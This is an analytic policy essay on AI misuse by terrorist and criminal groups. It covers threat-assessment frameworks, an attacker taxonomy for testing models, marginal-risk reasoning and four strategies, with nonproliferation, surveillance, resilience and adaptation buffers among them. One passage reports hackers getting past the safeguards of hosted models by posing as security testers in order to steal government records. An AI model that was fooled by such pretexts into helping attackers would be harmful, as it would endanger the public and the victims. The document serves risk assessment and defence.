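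Pre-emption, which means striking first to prevent an expected attack, may therefore look better to the state than living under the threat. Suppose the attack would do 100 units of damage, and a raid has an 80% chance of ending the threat but provokes the attack if it fails. The expected damage from the raid is 20. If the state gives in, there may still be a 10% chance of an attack later, because of an accident, a quarrel among the members or a new demand. The expected damage from giving in is then 10, plus the harm done by the concession itself, including the encouragement it gives to other groups. The state prefers the raid if the concession does more than 10 units of harm. If the state is 95% sure a raid would work, the expected damage from the raid is only 5, and the state prefers it even if the concession does no harm.

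The threat is more likely to restrain the state if nobody can find the group, or if a raid is likely to miss someone who can carry out the attack. Even then, the state has good reason to keep searching, repair the systems the group might attack and prepare for the harm an attack would cause. It can hardly promise never to arrest people who have threatened mass murder, so the group cannot expect lasting safety. The group may have to keep renewing its threat, and each message gives investigators another chance to trace the group.

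A state that acts hastily may also strike the wrong people. In August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. American officials suspected the factory was helping Osama bin Laden obtain chemical weapons. It made medicines, and the evidence linking it to chemical weapons was weak. A group that used AI to fake a dangerous capability could provoke a similar mistake. If the group also left a false trail, the state might strike people who had threatened nobody.

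## Frameworks for assessing the threat and choosing a response

Before a government can sensibly choose between arresting a group's members, making them an offer and protecting their likely targets, it has to judge how dangerous the group is, which governments have sometimes done badly. American officials misjudged what the al-Shifa factory was making, and Japanese police were slow to see what Aum Shinrikyo was preparing.

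Analysts usually rate a threat by intent (what the group wants to do), capability (whether it has the skills and equipment) and opportunity (whether it can reach a vulnerable target). In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer described the threat that one government perceives from another as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so there is no threat if either is zero. A sect that wants a pandemic but cannot grow a virus scores low, and so does a laboratory that could grow one but doesn't want to hurt anybody.

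Analysts rate the threat using informers' reports, intercepted messages, purchases, travel and past attacks. Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre rates the threat to the country on a five-step scale from "low" (an attack is highly unlikely) to "critical" (an attack is highly likely in the near future). Police can use the rating to decide how alert to be, but it gives little indication of how much harm an attack would do. The US Department of Homeland Security tried to include the harm by multiplying the threat by the target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. In 2010, the National Research Council objected that these numbers depend on each other when the adversary can think. A government that strengthens one target makes it less vulnerable, but may increase the threat to another.

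AI mainly affects capability, and can also make it harder to observe. Analysts can infer a group's skills from the specialists it recruits and the training it arranges. A cell that downloads a model may gain some of a programmer's skills without recruiting or training anyone, so analysts could underrate it until it attacks.

### Profiling attackers before a release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to consider groups that may not exist yet, and it cannot withdraw the model if it misjudges them. Zhang's August 2026 taxonomy is meant mainly for such developers. The developer imagines a kind of attacker it is worried about and rates it on six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows both ends of each scale and the tiers Zhang chose for an invented five-person gang that breaks into computers for money.

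| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The gang's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | Types requests into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | Builds tools and workflows around models |
| Knowledge of the field, such as biology or hacking | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organization | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more | About four to twelve people with an informal leader |
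| Equipment and facilities | What anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities | Its own purpose-built equipment |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | A day to a week |

The 29 tiers combine into 12,500 possible profiles. Zhang based some of the boundaries between tiers on records of real attacks. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars, whereas Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter took 20 days or less to plan and another quarter took more than 285 days.

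The developer can use a finished profile to decide how to test its model. Since the gang knows little about its targets, Zhang suggests testing whether the model can supply the missing knowledge over several sessions. Zhang's other example is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and has access to a university laboratory. This person already has the knowledge, so Zhang suggests having trained biologists use the model to plan long tasks instead of giving novices factual questions. The developer would describe its profiles in its safety policy and explain, with each new model, how the tests matched them. An outside body could then check both.

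Most developers describe attackers much more vaguely. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found that four (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker for either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" in its section on such weapons. The start-up Magic was more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. If two companies each report that a model gives attackers little help, but one tested for a novice and the other for a well-funded team, nobody can compare their results.

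The taxonomy needs more testing. In both of Zhang's examples, the chosen tier implies more skill with AI than the written description does. Zhang describes the gang's skill as intermediate but puts it in the advanced tier. The researcher has hardly used anything beyond consumer chatbots but is in the tier for people who run their own models. Two developers might therefore rate the same attacker differently, and Zhang does not report testing how often they would.

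A group's size may also understate what it can do with AI agents. The Yemen cell, for example, used agents in place of extra programmers. A developer that assumed a cell of four could do only four people's work would not test its model rigorously enough.

Zhang's attributes describe attackers' abilities but not their goals. That is reasonable for testing a model, but a government can't tell from a profile whether it could deter a group. A gang that wants money and a sect that wants a massacre could have the same six tiers. The government would also need to know what the members fear losing and whether anyone can speak for them.

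*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) takes more account of the society that a model enters. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the developer also known as Zhipu. They estimate risk from four inputs: where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. Because a publisher can't add safeguards to copies that others already have, they want warning signs to trigger further testing of open-weight models at a lower level of capability than for closed ones.

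Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying these models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. This may underestimate smaller attackers, since even a small gang can afford to rent the computers needed for some of these models.

### Whether laboratories neglect ordinary terrorism

In *Closing the Gap* (2026), Nathan Heath, who founded an AI safety start-up, argues that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on catastrophes and overlook the attacks that terrorists most often attempt. He says none of them treats terrorism as a distinct area of risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists, but only as people who might seek weapons such as biological or nuclear ones. A chatbot that helped someone plan a bombing that killed six people might not cross any of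 the companies' thresholds.

All three companies do forbid customers from using their models for terrorism, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported tests involving extremism when releasing models. But a usage policy, unlike a risk framework, does not commit a company to particular safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Heath finds a similar gap in government. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not list terrorist use as a separate risk, and the UK AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism.

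Heath recommends regular tests focused on terrorism, a system for sharing information about how terrorists misuse models, and permanent staff at government AI institutes who work on terrorism. His company uses the results of such tests to give advice on governance, so he has a commercial interest in more testing. He acknowledges that some terrorism scholars think the danger is overstated because terrorists have mostly just experimented with AI.

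Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* reports that Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, also wants governments and companies to shift their attention to an "operational middle ground", where AI helps groups with routine problems before they can attempt anything worse. Information about such uses is scattered among intelligence agencies, companies and researchers. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre to bring it together.

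The companies' priorities are easier to defend if we compare expected deaths. Suppose AI leads to 20 extra bombings a year, each killing five people, and adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million. The bombings would kill 100 people a year and the pandemic 1,000 on average, so a company with only one testing team should probably start with pandemic risk. But the chance of a pandemic is a guess, while investigators can count bombings and learn from them. A company that looked into ordinary attacks might also discover groups that would later try something worse.

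### Marginal risk

A new model may add little to the danger a group already poses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add compared with either closed models or older tools such as web search. Marginal risk is assessed for society as a whole, rather than for a single group as uplift is.

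A conference report, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), lists the six steps of their method. Here they are with an invented example:

1. Specify the threat. A gang of five uses an open model to lock a small hospital's computers.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. The gang has a 2% chance of success with a search engine and a 10% chance with a hosted model that it has tricked into helping.
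3. Examine the existing defences. The hospital has backups, and the hosted model's provider bans suspicious accounts.
4. Estimate what the open model adds. It raises the gang's chance to 15%, which is 5 percentage points more than with the hosted model and 13 more than with the search engine.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition. If one software update would stop the new attacks, the release is less worrying than if the hospital needed new equipment.
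6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty. The estimate of 15% might come from a simulated network that nobody was defending.

Two analysts could disagree about this release just because one compares it with search engines and the other with hosted models. An article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites an MIT study as a warning of what can go wrong when researchers make no such comparison.

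Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams. They found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. This means researchers had not measured the risk well, not that it was low. The finding also predates open models that can take over a simulated corporate network, though tests of those models do not measure marginal risk either.

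Marginal risk can also be misleading if each new model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose six companies publish open models one after another, and each model raises a gang's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say its model added little, but the gang's chance has gone from 10% to 22%. Comparing every model with what attackers could do in 2024 would show the total increase, though it would be unfair to blame the last company for all of it.

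### One danger from many groups

A government has to worry about every group that might attack. If there are n groups, and each has the same chance p of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expression in brackets is the chance that one group does not attack successfully. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that none of the n groups does.

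| Groups | Each group's yearly chance | Average attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

A danger that looks negligible in any one group can therefore be large for society. Halving each group's chance of success reduces the total risk from 63% to 39%, while instead cutting the number of groups from 1,000 to 100 reduces it to 10%. Making each of the 1,000 groups ten times less likely to succeed lowers the risk by the same amount, as the last row shows, because the total depends roughly on the number of groups multiplied by each group's chance.

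Deterrence has to meet a high standard when many groups could cause a catastrophe. A threat that dissuaded 900 of 1,000 groups would be a great success by the standards of criminal justice, but the remaining 100 would together still have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The risk would be higher if the groups that ignored the threat were also the most capable.

Real groups differ widely in how likely they are to succeed, which can help the police. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 groups each have a 5% chance of succeeding in a year and the other 990 each have a 0.05% chance. The average is still about 0.1%, and the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. If the police find and stop the ten most dangerous groups, the chance falls to 39%. Stopping 1% of the groups would achieve as much as halving every group's chance of success.

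The assumption that groups succeed or fail independently is doubtful, because many may use the same model or exploit the same software flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone publishes an unusually dangerous model this year. If that happens, each of the 1,000 groups has a 0.91% chance of success; otherwise, each has a 0.01% chance. The average chance per group is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one attack falls from 63% to about 19%. The expected number of attacks is still one, because there would be about nine on average if the model were published. Hospitals and police that could cope with one attack might not cope with nine at once.

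The inputs are even less certain. Nobody knows how many groups would attempt such an attack, and attacks of this size are too rare to measure each group's yearly chance of carrying one out. If that chance were 0.01% for each of the 1,000 groups, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 10%, but if it were 1%, an attack would be almost certain. The formula is therefore useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions, but a government shouldn't treat 63% as a forecast.

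### Four strategies

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how to respond. Four well-known proposals differ mainly in whether they try to keep powerful tools from dangerous groups, monitor the people who might use them, or prepare everyone else for an attack.

**Nonproliferation.** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reserve deterrence for rival states. They expect a state that tries to dominate the world with AI to hold back if its rivals threaten to sabotage its data centres. Terrorists are less predictable, in their view, so governments should limit what terrorists can do instead of trying to influence what they want. They propose to do this by controlling three things:

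- **Chips.** Governments would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the records said. Chips could also measure signal delays to work out which country they were in, and stop working if someone moved them without permission.
- **Weights.** Companies would protect their models well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, though not the most capable states. Governments would agree not to allow the release of weights for models above certain levels of capability, such as that of an expert virologist.
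- **Model behaviour.** Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive help. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any of these measures to be perfect, so they want several layers. They say nonproliferation gives governments time to make society more resilient but is not a permanent solution. They would share technology freely when it mostly helps defenders, and restrict it when it could cause a catastrophe and favours attackers.

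**Preventive policing and global governance.** In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, he argues, a few people in a large enough population would have used one, whatever the punishment.

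Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom considers slowing dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough. His general remedies are preventive policing that can stop almost anyone before they act, and global governance strong enough to make every country take part.

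To show how far such policing might go, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software and officials would check the recordings for signs of a forbidden act. He recognizes that a government could use such a system to oppress people. He argues only that if the urn contains a black ball that individuals can use, a society that rules out this kind of surveillance may not survive.

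**Resilience.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal risk framework, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that nonproliferation can last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that trying to enforce it would concentrate AI in a few companies and governments, leaving everyone else unprepared if someone broke into one of those companies or a government abused its position.

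Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks take place rather than inside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, whereas an email filter can check the sender, the links and the number of recipients. Their idea of resilience includes better software security, more incident reporting and stronger institutions. Many of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI proved less dangerous than expected. They also want defenders to have wide access to AI, including through open models.

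**Adaptation buffers.** Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in April 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse. Building a model with any given ability gets steadily cheaper, so keeping that ability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and software. But when an ability first appears, only a few companies can afford to produce it. Toner calls the time until it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, and wants governments and companies to use that time to prepare.

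Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the interval in much this way, by giving defenders early access. Toner's strategy and the resilience approach include many of the same defences. Toner's strategy also sets a deadline and gives a reason to test the most advanced models carefully even if their abilities will eventually spread.

### One gang with an open model

Suppose that in January a company releases a closed model that can take over a poorly defended network. In July, another company publishes an open model that is just as good. Zhang's gang of five downloads it, rents computers and starts looking for small hospitals to extort.

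A similar gang has already done something comparable with hosted models. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a small group of fairly unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. They got past the safeguards by pretending to be security testers. The gang in the invented case doesn't have to pretend, and no AI company can see its requests.

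| Strategy | What it recommends | What it costs in liberty and openness | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Test the open model before July and block its release if it is too dangerous; track chips and check who rents them | Researchers, small firms and poorer countries lose access; chip owners and customers lose some privacy | One country allows publication, and the model runs on hardware that is too common to track |
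| Preventive policing and global governance | Watch for people preparing attacks, and make every country enforce the same rules | Potentially most people's privacy, and some of each country's independence | Police miss the gang, a country refuses to take part, or officials abuse the system |
| Resilience | Repair and isolate hospital networks, keep tested backups, and let defenders use the open model | Little directly, though public money and some security rules would be needed | Hospitals do not act, or the attack is one that no affordable defence can stop |
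| Using the interval | Use January to July to find flaws, repair them and warn hospitals | Temporary secrecy and unequal access to the closed model | The interval is too short, or nobody notices the new ability in January |

Nonproliferation can help most before July, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that restricting chips limits rogue actors because computing power largely determines how capable a model is. That is a good reason to expect that a gang couldn't train such a model itself, but this gang has downloaded one that somebody else paid to train. Checks on rented computers could still catch the gang or stop it from running thousands of agents.

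Hendrycks and colleagues' reason for giving up on deterrence is weaker for a gang than for a sect, because arrests and unpaid ransoms may change the gang members' minds. A government that follows their advice on AI chips and model weights has no reason to stop trying to deter criminals.

Preventive policing might find the gang in August, but it would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a monitoring system covers ten million people who use powerful models or rent accelerators, and 1,000 of them are planning serious crimes. If the system flags 99% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else, it flags 990 criminals and nearly 100,000 innocent people, so less than 1% of those flagged are guilty. Police would have to investigate all of them or find another way to choose among them. The innocent people flagged would include security researchers, whose work looks much like the gang's.

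Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance is meant for dangers far greater than a locked hospital network. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. This gang does far less harm than that, so his argument gives little support for it here. Ordinary policing, with warrants and informers, raises the gang's risk of capture with much less harm to everyone else.

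Resilience deals directly with what the gang is trying to do, but a small hospital can become resilient only if someone pays for the work and checks that it has been done. Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy restricts freedom less than the others do, but more of its cost falls on the organizations that might be attacked.

Toner's interval would help only if hospitals used it to repair their systems. Suppose that, starting in January, 15% of the hospitals that are still vulnerable do so each month. By July, 38% would still be vulnerable, and a gang trying hospitals at random would need two or three attempts on average to find one. If the interval lasted a year, only 14% would still be vulnerable, and the gang would need about seven attempts. AI agents can make seven attempts quickly, so a longer interval helps most when attempts are slow or expensive, or when a failed one alerts the police.

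The strategies can support each other because they work at different times. Delaying the open model from July to October would give hospitals three more months to make repairs, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues say nonproliferation should help. The delay would help less if hospitals didn't use it. Hospitals would also make repairs faster if security companies had access to a good model, so restrictions that kept the open model from defenders could cancel part of the benefit.

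The order of preference would change if the case were biological. If the open model were as good as an expert virologist, six months would not be enough to prepare vaccines against an unknown disease. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that investing in defences can make up for the wide availability of models, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prepare to halt the development of dangerous AI. They compare four possible futures and rate the risk of misuse as high only in the one where governments continue to regulate AI lightly.

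Those ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and laboratory work is still an obstacle for small groups. But a mistaken release would be much harder to recover from in biology than in the hospital case, so the argument for blocking publication is strongest for models that give substantial help with biological weapons. For the gang, a government would probably do better to combine ordinary policing with a publicly funded programme of repairs and backups that starts in January.
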